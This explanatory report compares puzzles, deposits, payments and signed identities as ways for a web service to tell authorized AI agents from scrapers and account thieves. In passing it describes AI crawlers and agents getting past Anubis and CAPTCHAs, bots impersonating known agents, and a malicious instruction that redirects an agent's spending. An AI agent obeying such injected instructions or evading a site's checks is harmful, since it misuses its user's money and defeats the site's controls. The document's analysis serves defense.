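| Share of spam that the filter flags | Spammer's average cost | Compared with a legitimate sender |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 350 seconds | 6.4 times as much |
| 10% | 272 seconds | 5.0 times as much |
| 5% | 184 seconds | 3.4 times as much |
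| 1% | 55 seconds | the same |

If the filter can't tell spam from other email, spammers and other senders must do the same amount of work. The filter and the sender's record determine how much work the puzzle requires, so the puzzle itself does nothing to separate the two groups. The scheme does use the filter well, though, because a sender has to avoid being flagged 14 times in a row. Even a filter that catches one spam email in ten therefore makes spam take five times as much work to send.

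In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu compares the change to moving from cash, which has the same value whoever hands it over, to a credit card, which depends on somebody's records. Liu reports that the scheme would work if trusted senders did no computation and everybody else computed for more than 400 seconds. That makes it a list of approved senders with a slow alternative for other senders.

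Newcomers bear most of the burden. A legitimate new sender needs about 82 minutes of computing for its first 14 emails. Liu and Camp consider this acceptable because, according to the email security company CipherTrust, more than 95 percent of email from unfamiliar addresses was malicious. A shop can't assume that most first-time customers are malicious, and the shoe buyer who visits once would leave rather than wait through 350 seconds of computing.

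*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2018) uses a filter to classify each message instead of relying on the sender's record. The sender must do an hour of computing if the filter flags the email as suspicious, and none otherwise. If the filter is right 99.9 percent of the time, a legitimate email takes 3.6 seconds of computing on average, and spam takes almost 1,000 times as much. A filter that good could block spam outright, but Gardner-Stephen argues that a puzzle makes its mistakes less harmful, since the sender of a wrongly flagged email can still get it delivered. A mail server could therefore set a puzzle for any message with even a 5 percent chance of being spam, a threshold far too strict for blocking.

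### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defense against crawlers that collect training data for AI models. Crawler traffic from Amazon had repeatedly overwhelmed the developer Xe Iaso's source code server, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Devs Say AI Crawlers Dominate Traffic*. Blocking the crawlers failed because they changed their names and came from home internet addresses. Iaso then wrote Anubis, a program that makes each new visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before loading a website. Anubis had almost 200,000 downloads within months, and 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* lists the United Nations agency UNESCO and the video software project FFmpeg among its users.

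A browser that solves the puzzle receives a pass that lasts a week. By default, the hash has to begin with 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. In *Anubis*, Ormandy estimated in August 2025 how long a crawler would need to compute passes for every protected site, using the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub (a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects) as a stand-in for the number of sites. A small cloud computer of the kind Google offers for free tried about two million hashes a second, so a week's passes for all 11,508 sites would take about six minutes.

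That estimate assumes one pass per site per week. A crawler that keeps changing its address may need more, because Iaso's puzzle uses details of the visitor's request. Even if Anubis required a new solution for every page, the same small computer could solve about 32 puzzles a second, or a million in under nine hours. At a hypothetical rental price of one cent an hour, copying a million pages would cost about nine cents in computing, while the scraper that earns a cent per page would take in $10,000.

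Proof of work burdens people more than automated programs, mostly by making them wait. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) estimates that the default puzzle takes 1.3 milliseconds in an optimized program and 130 milliseconds in a browser. With loading and reloading, a person waits between one and five seconds. These figures are rough, but even two seconds of a user's time is worth one cent at $18 an hour, about 100,000 times the cost of solving the same puzzle on a small cloud computer.

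### Crawlers that can't solve the puzzle and crawlers that won't pay

Some website operators report relief from crawlers after installing Anubis, although by these numbers it shouldn't deter any. In *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, Brucker (2025) reports using it "with quite some success" to protect servers similar to ones that crawlers had made unusable elsewhere.

In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso attributes the tool's effect mainly to the browser features it requires, rather than to the price of solving its puzzle. Most AI scrapers can't run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, so they can't start the puzzle. Those that can run it usually lack newer browser features that Anubis needs. Anubis admits any scraper that solves the puzzle, because by then it is "functionally a browser." In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI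 Bot Scrapers*, Iaso also calls Anubis an "uncaptcha" and describes the computation as a way to prove that a visitor can run JavaScript.

A site could find out why crawlers stay away by changing the puzzle's difficulty. If the amount of computation deters them, making the puzzle 16 times easier should bring some of them back. If they can't run it, an easier puzzle would keep out just as many and shorten the wait for everyone else. The project's developers also seem to have had doubts. A comment on rbanffy's *Sometimes CPU cores are odd*, which links to their blog, quotes them as writing that the proof-of-work challenge "may have been a mistake."

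If a crawler can't run the puzzle, a programmer has to fix that only once. Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, gave this as a reason for not adopting something like Anubis. In *re: ai bot traffic*, he predicted that scrapers would add the code they needed as soon as the puzzles got in their way. Brucker likewise expected crawlers to adapt once enough websites used Anubis.

By August 2025, AI crawlers had learned to solve the Anubis puzzles at Codeberg, a site that hosts source code, and were slowing the site down badly, according to a Codeberg statement that Pro reposted in *Codeberg*. The puzzles can still help some sites while crawlers adapt to them on others, because crawler operators have the most reason to adapt where there is the most to copy.

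A controlled test supports the same conclusion. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 automated tools between January and May 2026 on websites with different defenses, including Anubis. Anubis stopped plain scrapers, which download pages without a browser. Some of the six AI agents got past every defense in the test, including Anubis combined with a CAPTCHA and two kinds of blocking rule.

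Anubis therefore separates visitors by their software. At the shop, the shoe buyer and the password tester use the same browser, so both pass. Other authorized agents may fail, because a chatbot may use a plain scraper to fetch a page for its user, as Fayolle and colleagues note. Zakaria ran into Anubis after asking a language model to read a public archive of Linux discussions. The model eventually got through, but a simpler assistant would have failed a check that a better-equipped scraper passes.

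### Which abuse can a computing cost deter?

In a comment on flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, tptacek argues that proof of work is most effective when attackers need vast numbers of attempts. Someone guessing passwords may try millions of wrong ones for each right one, so the attacker does nearly all of the computing. Spam is similar, since only a few emails in 100,000 lead to a sale, but a scraper succeeds on every attempt.

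Suppose every attempt requires a new solution and the adversary rents Ormandy's small computer for one cent an hour. Zakaria estimates that the shoe buyer's browser runs at about a quarter of that computer's speed. The table lists how long the puzzle must take the adversary to cancel out the value of each attempt, and how long the shoe buyer would then wait.

| Attempt | Value to the adversary | Time on the rented computer | Time in the shoe buyer's browser | Cost of waiting |
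|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guess with one chance in 100,000 of a $2 account | 0.002 cents | 7 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 cents |
| Spam message | 0.005 cents | 18 seconds | 75 seconds | 38 cents |
| Page copied by a low-value scraper | 0.05 cents | 3 minutes | 13 minutes | $3.77 |
| Page copied by the one-cent scraper | 1 cent | 1 hour | 4 hours | $75 |

The shoe buyer will accept a cost of at most 50 cents, so a slightly longer puzzle separates the two types in the first two rows but not in the others. Even in those two rows, the separation depends on the hardware. If the adversary's computer were 100 times as fast as the browser for the same rent, as Zakaria estimates, the user would wait 12 minutes for the puzzle in the first row. An adversary with hijacked machines pays no rent.

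Proof of work separates the two types considerably better when nobody is waiting. An agent that shops overnight can leave its computer working for 13 minutes, which costs about 0.2 cents at a cent an hour. The shoe buyer then pays roughly four times as much per puzzle as the low-value scraper but values admission 1,000 times as much, so its cost is much lower relative to the value of getting in. A computing cost may suit patient agents better than it suits people, although a shop would have to keep the number of puzzles per visit low.

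A more expensive computation could help when a user is waiting, because it would cost the scraper more for each second of delay. Xu and Li's test, which takes a language model to pass, costs about 0.08 cents at the price assumed earlier, which is more than the low-value scraper earns from a page. If the model answers in three seconds, the user's wait costs 1.5 cents. The scraper could use a cheaper model, but it would still have to pay for one on every page.

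A site that mainly wants to stay online can also use proof of work to slow visitors down, even if their visits remain profitable. In Back's version for servers, the difficulty rises when the server is busy. Suppose a site can deliver 20 pages a second and requires a puzzle for each. At the default Anubis difficulty, one small computer solving 32 puzzles a second could use up all of that capacity. Requiring one more zero digit makes the puzzle 16 times harder, so filling the site would take ten such computers. Anubis actually accepts a single solution for a week, so the site would also need to limit how many pages each solution covers.

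None of this helps against a thief who already has a working password. The puzzle would have to run for 200 hours on the rented computer to cost the thief $2, which is what the account is worth.

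## Do payments and deposits separate where puzzles fail?

An operator can buy a puzzle answer for a fraction of a cent or run a computation on a hijacked machine, but it is harder to pay less than a set fee. If the shop charges two cents for entry, the scraper and the shoe buyer both pay two cents, whereas with a puzzle the shoe buyer's agent could pay 25 times as much as the scraper. The shop also keeps the fee, while the effort spent on a puzzle benefits nobody.

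Like any burden that is equal for everyone, a fee can keep out the scraper and still admit the shoe buyer, but a fee high enough to stop the account thief also stops the shoe buyer. Soysa, Buyya and Nath, in *GridEmail*, describe the underlying problem for email, where a price selects the messages a recipient wants only if senders and the recipient value the same messages most.

Everyone who enters pays a fee, whereas the service returns a deposit to the operator unless it finds abuse. A deposit's cost can therefore depend on what the agent does after admission.

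### The deposit condition

Let K be the deposit, d the probability that an adversarial agent forfeits it, and e the probability that an authorized agent forfeits it by mistake. The authorized agent takes part if its expected loss, eK, is at most v_A. The adversarial agent stays away if its expected loss, dK, is more than v_M. Both conditions hold when

v_M/d < K ≤ v_A/e.

Suppose the shop catches one thief in five and wrongly accuses one authorized agent in 1,000. If v_M is $2.00 and v_A is 50 cents, any deposit above $10 and up to $500 separates thieves from authorized agents. With a $25 deposit, the thief expects to lose $5 to gain $2, while the shoe buyer expects to lose 2.5 cents to gain 50 cents.

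A suitable deposit exists whenever d/e is greater than v_M/v_A. Here d/e is 200 and v_M/v_A is 4. The deposit's advantage over a fee comes entirely from the shop's ability to recognize abuse after the fact. If the shop accused thieves and shoe buyers equally often, the deposit would work just like a fee.

This calculation assumes the thief keeps the $2.00 even when caught. If the shop can also cancel the theft, a deposit of just over $8 is enough.

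A deposit keeps its full effect when a thief reuses it, unlike an entry fee, which is spread over every use of the credential. A thief who keeps breaking into accounts until the shop catches it will get into five on average, gaining $10 in total, and then lose the deposit, so the minimum deposit is still $10. This assumes that the shop has a chance to catch the thief before each new theft. If complaints take a month to arrive, a thief could break into 100 accounts in one night and gain $200 while losing only one $10 deposit. The shop would need a separate deposit for each login, or a limit on how many logins one deposit can cover at a time.

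### What it costs to leave money behind

An operator can't use the money while the shop holds it. Let ρ be the cost of tying up one dollar for the holding period. At 10 percent interest a year, a 30-day hold costs about 0.8 cents per dollar. Both types bear this cost, so the condition becomes

v_M/(d + ρ) < K ≤ v_A/(e + ρ).

The highest deposit the shoe buyer will accept falls from $500 to $54. At these rates, tying up the money costs the shoe buyer about eight times as much as the risk of a false accusation. The range also narrows when the shop catches fewer thieves or accuses more authorized agents.

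| Thieves caught | Authorized agents wrongly accused | Deposits that work if holding is free | Deposits that work with a 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | $10 to $500 | $10 to $54 |
| 5% | 0.1% | $40 to $500 | $35 to $54 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $200 to $500 | none |
| 20% | 1% | $10 to $50 | $10 to $27 |
| 5% | 1% | $40 to $50 | none |
| 20% | 5% | none | none |

Even with the detection rates in the first row, the range closes if the deposit is held long enough, which is about eight months at 10 percent interest.

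### A bond on every first message

The best-developed proposal of this kind is the "attention bond" for email, described in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006). Each recipient announces an amount that strangers must put at risk to have a message delivered. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money or return it. Known senders can be put on an exempt list, much as Back wanted to exempt regular correspondents from proof of work.

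Their model assigns each message one value to its sender and another to its recipient. Suppose that sending is free and that a message from a colleague or an advertiser is worth between zero and 20 cents to its sender, with every value equally likely. After accounting for reading time, a colleague's message is worth an average of 10 cents to the recipient, and an advertiser's costs the recipient an average of 10 cents. To gain the most, the recipient should take, on average, half the difference between a message's highest possible value to the sender and its average value to the recipient, which is 5 cents per message from colleagues and 15 cents from advertisers. With a 15-cent bond, the recipient would keep every advertiser's bond and one in three of the colleagues' bonds.

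Loder and colleagues prove that wanted senders (G) pay less than unwanted ones (B) if and only if

average r_G − average r_B > highest s_G − highest s_B,

where r is the value to the recipient and s the value to the sender. In the example, the left side is 20 cents and the right side is zero. If colleagues' messages were worth up to $1 to them, the right side would be 80 cents. The recipient would then do best by taking 45 cents from colleagues, three times as much as from advertisers.

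The paper calls the outcome a separating equilibrium because unwanted senders face higher costs, but some of them still send messages. In the example, three-quarters of colleagues' messages are worth more than 5 cents to the sender and a quarter of advertisers' messages are worth more than 15 cents, so all of these still arrive.

The paper also shows that bonds can do better than a perfect filter. Such a filter blocks a message that would cost the recipient 3 cents of attention and earn the sender 10. With a 5-cent bond, the message goes through and both sides gain. In another version of the model, a flat tax on messages never does better than bonds for society as a whole, unless the people who like only the less valuable kind of message are willing to give it up. A tax high enough to stop unwanted messages of that kind would stop the wanted ones too.

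Like Hartline and Roughgarden's results, these count every participant's gain as a benefit, even a thief's. They also assume that recipients learn what kind of sender they are dealing with by reading one message, and that nobody can afford to take over an identity that another sender is using. These assumptions about email may not hold for a shop, since an account thief takes over a customer's identity and the shop may not find out until the customer complains. In Loder and colleagues' model, the recipient could keep every unwanted sender's bond, whereas the shop in the example catches one thief in five.

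If the shop could recognize a thief that reliably, their condition would hold easily. An authorized agent is worth $82 more to the shop than a thief, and because the thief values admission more than the agent does, the shop can take more from the thief.

### What crawlers and agents pay now

The payment systems that companies have built for crawlers and agents mostly charge fees. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes one for websites that want AI companies to pay for copying their pages. A site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers to charge. The crawler accepts the price in its request header, and Stripe handles the payment. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), crawlers that Cloudflare has verified can look up the participating sites, and the system was still in limited testing that December.

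By July 2026, Cloudflare was moving from pay per crawl to "pay per use", PPC Land reports. Under the new model, publishers are paid when their content appears in an AI service's results or creates value in some other way, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Because the payment comes after use, it can't work as a challenge that crawlers must pass before getting access. The original version did sell access, but any screening of crawlers came from Cloudflare's verification.

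Licensing comes closer to testing authorization, because a contract names a company and can define how it may use the content. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms over the preceding year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Licensing is practical for large AI companies, but a person buying shoes is unlikely to negotiate a license.

Intermediaries such as TollBit and Skyfire make paid access available to smaller operators. Akamai, which works with both, says that publishers usually base the price on what a human visit earns in advertising. If 1,000 visits earn $5, a page would cost half a cent, which the one-cent scraper would pay. If the scraper does no harm beyond the lost advertising, the fee covers the publisher's loss, and the publisher no longer needs to know who is visiting. No fee the thief would pay could cover the shop's loss, because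 the theft costs the shop $80 and earns the thief only $2.

Skyfire's KYAPay protocol ties each payment to information about who is acting and for whom. The payment itself only buys access, but the identity information could help a service check authorization.

An adversary can also avoid the paid entrance. If the shop charges agents two cents but lets people in free after a puzzle, the scraper can pose as a person and buy the answer for 0.2 cents. At a sample of publishers, Akamai found eight times as much traffic from undeclared web scrapers as from declared AI bots. It attributes part of the difference to AI bots obeying sites' instructions to stay away. A fee charged only to crawlers that identify themselves would therefore miss most of the scraping at those sites.

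### 138 million payments, but from whom?

The x402 protocol lets any program pay as part of a web request. The server answers with a price and the status code 402 ("Payment Required"). The program then repeats its request with a signed permission to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator checks the permission, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

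The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and Visa, Mastercard and Google are now among the 40 members of its foundation. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents.

Most of these payments probably aren't purchases from independent sellers. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. They grouped digital wallets partly by who had funded them, then checked whether each payment left its group. About 21 percent of payments were circular, and another 64 percent stayed within a group. Some of the payments that stayed within a group may be legitimate, since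 an agent platform can fund all its customers' wallets from one account. At most $20.3 million of the total came from independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) applied different filters to $52.7 million in payments from three blockchains. About $25.6 million looked like commerce, and 0.6 to 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, seemed to come from AI agents. The estimate may be low because Hodge's tests exclude agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price. Monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

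These studies matter for the shop because, even with the full public record, researchers couldn't tell from a single payment whether an agent or a simple script had made it. Hodge points out that x402 wasn't designed to show who is responsible for a payment. It sells access and doesn't test authorization. Being able to pay hasn't always guaranteed access, either. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that could already pay in digital currency.

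x402 does show that tiny payments have become cheap to process. In *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008), John Levine objected that bonds would need a payment system far larger than any that existed, and noted that PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day. The payments that Ling and colleagues traced average almost that many a day, with transaction fees of about a quarter of a cent each. Taking a deposit and returning it would therefore cost around half a cent, which is small compared with the shoe buyer's 50-cent visit.

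### Deposits paid with other people's money

Levine also objected that criminals would send fake payments from fake banks. Stolen payment cards pose the same problem for the shop. Suppose a thief can buy card details for a tenth of the deposits they will cover. A $10 deposit then puts only $1 of the thief's own money at risk, and the shop would have to demand more than $100 to deter the thief, well over the $54 that the shoe buyer will accept with a 30-day hold. If the card's owner disputes the charge, the shop also loses the forfeited deposit.

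The mistake is especially easy to make at a login page. If the shop takes the deposit from the card stored in the customer's account, an account thief risks the victim's money and none of their own.

The shop can refuse stored cards and require an irreversible payment, such as a transfer of digital tokens. The thief would then have to risk money it could otherwise spend, unless it had also stolen the tokens. Honest customers would lose some protection too. Visa notes that there is no settled way to undo a mistaken payment when agents make thousands of payments an hour.

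### A service that profits from accusations

A shop that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to accuse innocent agents, because it earns $10 from a forfeited deposit and only $2 from an ordinary visit. Levine described a cruder version, in which scammers lure people into sending messages, then keep the bonds. A fake shop could do the same to agents that leave deposits automatically.

Loder and colleagues give several reasons a recipient might still return the bond. Returning it can show that the recipient wants further contact, and a good record attracts senders who couldn't afford to lose a bond. Recipients may also compete for senders, and people who expect to write to each other again may prefer to skip bonds. These reasons probably apply to an established shop with rivals, but not to a fake one whose operator plans to disappear.

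They also discuss a stronger remedy, which is to give forfeited money to a charity or a central fund. The shop would then gain nothing from a false accusation but would still want to catch thieves, since each one costs it $80. To stop fake shops, a third party could hold the deposits and release them only after reviewing the evidence, though each review could easily cost more than a small deposit.

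Keeping deposits small also helps. Ignoring the cost of tying up the money, the shoe buyer will tolerate a false accusation rate of up to 5 percent with a $10 deposit, but only 0.1 percent with a $500 deposit.

Sometimes the service catches the right agent but the wrong person pays. Visa describes a malicious instruction that redirects an agent's spending, and says it isn't clear whether the user, the agent platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible. If users lose their deposits whenever somebody tricks their agents, e could rise well above one in 1,000. Making the platform pay seems better, since it can do more than the user to prevent such tricks.

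### Customers who can't spare ten dollars

Someone who doesn't have $10 can't post the deposit, even if their expected loss is only one cent. Levine pointed out that a two-dollar bond would take a large part of a week's spending money from someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account either. Borrowing doesn't solve this, because at an interest rate of 100 percent a year, borrowing $10 for 30 days costs 82 cents, which is more than the visit is worth to the shoe buyer.

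An agent platform could post the deposit for its customers. At 10 percent interest, a $10 deposit costs the platform about 8 cents for the hold and 1 cent for false accusations. The platform also loses the deposit when the shop catches a customer stealing. If the shop catches a fifth of thieves, this adds 2 cents per visit when one customer in 100 is a thief and 20 cents when one in ten is.

The platform therefore has a reason to check its customers, and it knows more about them than the shop does. Without these checks, a thief could use the platform's deposits and risk none of their own money. The shop can also waive the deposit for customers with a good record, and offer slow, limited access to newcomers who can't pay.

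### Harm larger than any deposit

A $10 deposit can deter a thief who would cost the shop $80, because it has to outweigh only what the thief gains, not the harm to the shop. The harm does matter for compensation. If thieves come anyway, the shop collects an average of $2 from each and still loses $78.

A deposit can fail to deter a thief if the prize is large enough. With the same detection rates, an account worth $200 to a thief would need a deposit of more than $1,000, twice what the shoe buyer would accept even if holding the money were free. Some adversaries also aren't trying to make a profit. *STARVESPAM* (Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers in 2015 spent more than 200 bitcoins in fees on junk transactions to slow down the Bitcoin network. An unattended agent without a set budget may also ignore the loss.

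If an adversary wants profit, the shop can make each admission worth less, for instance by capping purchases, and ask for larger deposits only for riskier requests. An adversary that only wants to cause damage will pay whatever it can afford, so the shop has to rely on hard limits and blocking.

### Abuse found after the money has gone back

Only abuse that the shop finds during the holding period counts toward d. Suppose the shop identifies 2 percent of thieves within a day, 10 percent within 30 days and 20 percent within 120 days, as customers notice and complain. The rate of false accusations stays at 0.1 percent and interest at 10 percent a year.

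| Holding period | Deposits that work | Shoe buyer's expected cost at the lowest such deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $99 to $392 | 13 cents |
| 30 days | $19 to $54 | 17 cents |
| 120 days | $9 to $14 | 29 cents |

A shop can make up for catching few thieves in time by asking for a larger deposit. The one-day hold costs the shoe buyer the least on average, but only if the buyer has $99 to spare. A buyer with less money would be better off with the 120-day hold, despite the higher interest cost.

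A deposit doesn't work if the shop returns it before finding the abuse. The shop could instead delay the thief's gain, for example by waiting several days before shipping to a new address so the owner has time to object. It could also hold a small part of each deposit for longer, or use a contract to make the operator liable after returning the rest. A contract helps only if the shop knows whom to pursue, and a thief who signed up under a false name would already have the money.

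## Can signed identity and reputation do the separating?

A shop that discovers a theft after returning the deposit can still turn the thief away next time, provided it recognizes the thief. An operator with a good record also risks losing that record by cheating, even long after its deposit is returned. Both effects require an identity that can't be copied or easily replaced. Cryptographic signatures prevent copying very well, but they don't make it hard for a cheat to get a new identity.

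### Bots that borrow an agent's name

Websites have traditionally recognized welcome bots by their internet addresses and by the names they give in their requests, though any program can copy a name. A false name did little damage while sites let bots read pages but not submit forms. But an AI agent has to submit forms to book a hotel or buy shoes, so sites have reason to allow it.

Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) reports "with high confidence" that attackers are building and using bots that pose as agents from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a site lets ChatGPT submit login forms for its users, a bot that tests passwords could get the same access by claiming to be ChatGPT. Attackers can also impersonate whichever agent is easiest to copy. According to Radware, in November 2025 OpenAI was signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, but sites could identify Anthropic's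 ClaudeBot only by its name.

Radware sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. But the weakness also follows from the theory, because a name that takes no effort to claim can't separate authorized agents from adversarial ones. Radware advises sites to make automated clients pass a behavioral CAPTCHA or a proof-of-work check before they log in or pay. That would burden the shoe buyer's agent as well as the impostor, whereas a signature stops the impostor and adds almost no work for the agent.

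### A signed request, step by step

To use Web Bot Auth, an operator first generates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file on a website it controls. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that the public key confirms.

For each request, the agent signs the domain it is contacting, the directory's address, the current time and an expiry time. It sends the request with the signature, the directory's address and a list of what it signed.

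The shop fetches the directory and uses the public key to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests. If the signature matches and hasn't expired, someone with the operator's private key signed a message to this shop. An impostor that knows only the operator's name can't produce a matching signature.

The specification, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), treats the directory's address as the operator's identity. An operator can therefore replace its keys without losing its record. The shop has to remember which directory each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could sign with its own key, name another operator's directory, and have the shop blame that operator.

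A signature that covers only the shop's domain would also be valid for a request to any other page there. Anyone who obtained it could reuse it until it expired, so Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours. *Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare's guide for bot operators, says a minute is often enough. The signature also doesn't cover a form's contents unless the agent adds a digest of them, so a signed purchase may prove which platform contacted the shop but not what the agent ordered.

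### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth's rules for bots are still a draft, though they build on a general method for signing web requests that was published in February 2024. A working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history page for IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, had set April 2026 as the date for sending specifications to the IETF's reviewers.

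Companies began using the protocol while its details were still changing. In August 2026, Cloudflare's guide still required an older format for the directory's address, so an agent using the format that the September draft requires would have failed Cloudflare's check.

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore among the signers. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls its implementation experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network but counts a bot as verified only if its operator has registered.

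Because many authorized agents don't sign, the shop can infer little from a missing signature. Suppose 700 of 1,000 agents are authorized, 30 percent of those sign, and no adversarial agent does. Then 490 of the 790 unsigned agents are authorized, or 62 percent, which is not far below the 70 percent among all agents. If 95 percent of authorized agents signed, only 35 of the 335 unsigned agents would be authorized, and the shop would have good reason to reject every unsigned agent.

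### Signing is nearly free for both types

Adversarial agents can sign too. If a computer rented for a cent an hour makes 10,000 signatures a second, one cent pays for 36 million of them. Free software generates the keys, and a single domain can hold many key directories because each subdomain can have its own. A shop that keeps a separate record for every directory should therefore expect new identities to cost an adversary almost nothing.

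Meunier and Major write that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. They add that an agent can abandon one directory and start another. By contrast, Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, says signing will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. That assertion is only as credible as Browserbase's reputation and its checks on its customers.

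Suppose 1,000 requests claim to come from one agent platform, and 900 are authorized. Of the other 100, 60 come from impostors and 40 from the platform's own adversarial customers. Checking signatures removes the impostors, but 40 of the remaining 940 requests, or 4.3 percent, are still adversarial. If the shop gains $2 from each authorized request and loses $80 on each adversarial one, admitting all 940 would bring in $1,800 and lose $3,200. Besides signatures, the shop would need something that deters the platform's customers from abuse.

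### What an operator loses by misbehaving

Let p be the probability that the shop catches an abusive visit and cancels the standing of the identity behind it. Let W be what that standing is worth to the operator in future access, and F the price of a new identity with the same standing, including any time spent building a record. An operator that loses its standing can either do without it, which costs W, or replace it, which costs F. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so an abusive visit costs it p × min(W, F) on average. The threat deters abuse only if

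v_M ≤ p × min(W, F).

| Chance of being caught | Value of standing | Price of a new identity | Most valuable abuse deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 | $0.01 | 0.2 cents |
| 20% | $50 | $1 | 20 cents |
| 20% | $50 | $10 | $2.00 |
| 20% | $5 | $10 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $50 | $10 | 50 cents |

When a new identity costs one cent, even a standing worth $50 doesn't deter a scraper that earns a cent per page. In the fourth row, raising the price of a new identity wouldn't help, because the operator would give up a standing worth only $5.

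The rule works for operators that also have honest business at the shop. A thief with no honest use for the shop loses nothing if it can no longer do honest business there, so W is zero. The shop can still deter it by making the first identity expensive. If the shop catches one theft in five, the identity must cost more than $10. This is the same as the minimum deposit, but honest operators don't get the money back. The shoe buyer, who values each visit at 50 cents, would need more than 20 visits to recover that cost.

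Reputation should therefore be a stronger incentive for agent platforms than for the thieves among their customers. A platform that earns five cents a visit on 10,000 visits a month would lose $500 a month if the shop blocked its agents, so it has a reason to vet its customers. But cutting off the platform would also shut out its honest customers.

In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a narrower penalty. Its customers can use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). F then becomes the price of another account on the platform. If accounts are free, the thief opens a new one, so the shop still depends on the platform to make accounts hard to replace.

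Sites can also share their records, which makes a good standing more valuable. If ten shops share records, deterring a thief that steals from one shop at a time requires that it stand to lose at least $10 across all ten, or $1 per shop. A thief that steals from all ten at once gains $20, and at least one shop catches it 89 percent of the time, so it must stand to lose at least $22.40, or $2.24 per shop. Without shared records, it would have to stand to lose $10 at each shop. However, sharing records also means that an honest agent would lose its standing at all ten shops after one false accusation.

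Web Bot Auth gives sites no way to share these judgments, and the working group's charter excludes reputation. A company such as Cloudflare can itself judge conduct across many sites. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces a system that keeps checking whether verified bots follow sites' published instructions and slow down when asked. These checks raise p for crawlers that ignore the rules, but a thief using a stolen password can follow the instructions and slow down when asked.

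### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap identities

In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied a large community whose members repeatedly meet in pairs and can either cooperate or cheat. Anyone can leave and return under a new name for free. If members fully trusted newcomers, a cheat could exploit someone, change names and do it again. Newcomers therefore have to accept worse treatment until they have a record.

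Friedman and Resnick show that while names are free, no arrangement does substantially better than imposing dues on newcomers. Honest newcomers bear these dues too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. At the shop, dues raise F without a fee.

In their model, dues cost every member the same, but they may cost the shop's visitors very different amounts. Suppose a new agent can browse but not log in during its first 25 visits. By the earlier figures, the shoe buyer loses 40 cents of value on each visit, or $10 in total. If an idle visit costs a thief 0.2 cents, all 25 cost it five cents. The thief could also prepare hundreds of identities at the same time, so a waiting period alone wouldn't slow it for long.

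Paid orders work better as the dues for building a record. If a thief has to buy three pairs of shoes at $120 each and can resell them for $100, the record costs the thief $60. If the record is worth at least $60 to the thief, a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing it is an expected loss of $12, which would deter any abuse worth up to that amount. A customer who wants the shoes loses nothing. Requiring paid orders works less well if the thief pays with stolen cards or takes over an established account that already has the orders.

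### What did the user permit?

An operator's signature can identify the platform that runs the shoe buyer's agent, but it doesn't show that any user asked for shoes. Tobin South and colleagues propose a way to show this in "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025). Their design links a credential that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation credential that records what the user allows the agent to do. The delegation credential might permit that agent to buy one pair of running shoes for at most $130 before Friday.

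The shop would check that the credential is genuine and that the order stays within its limits. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) likewise recommends checking the operator's signature and the person's permission, then applying the service's own limits to the action.

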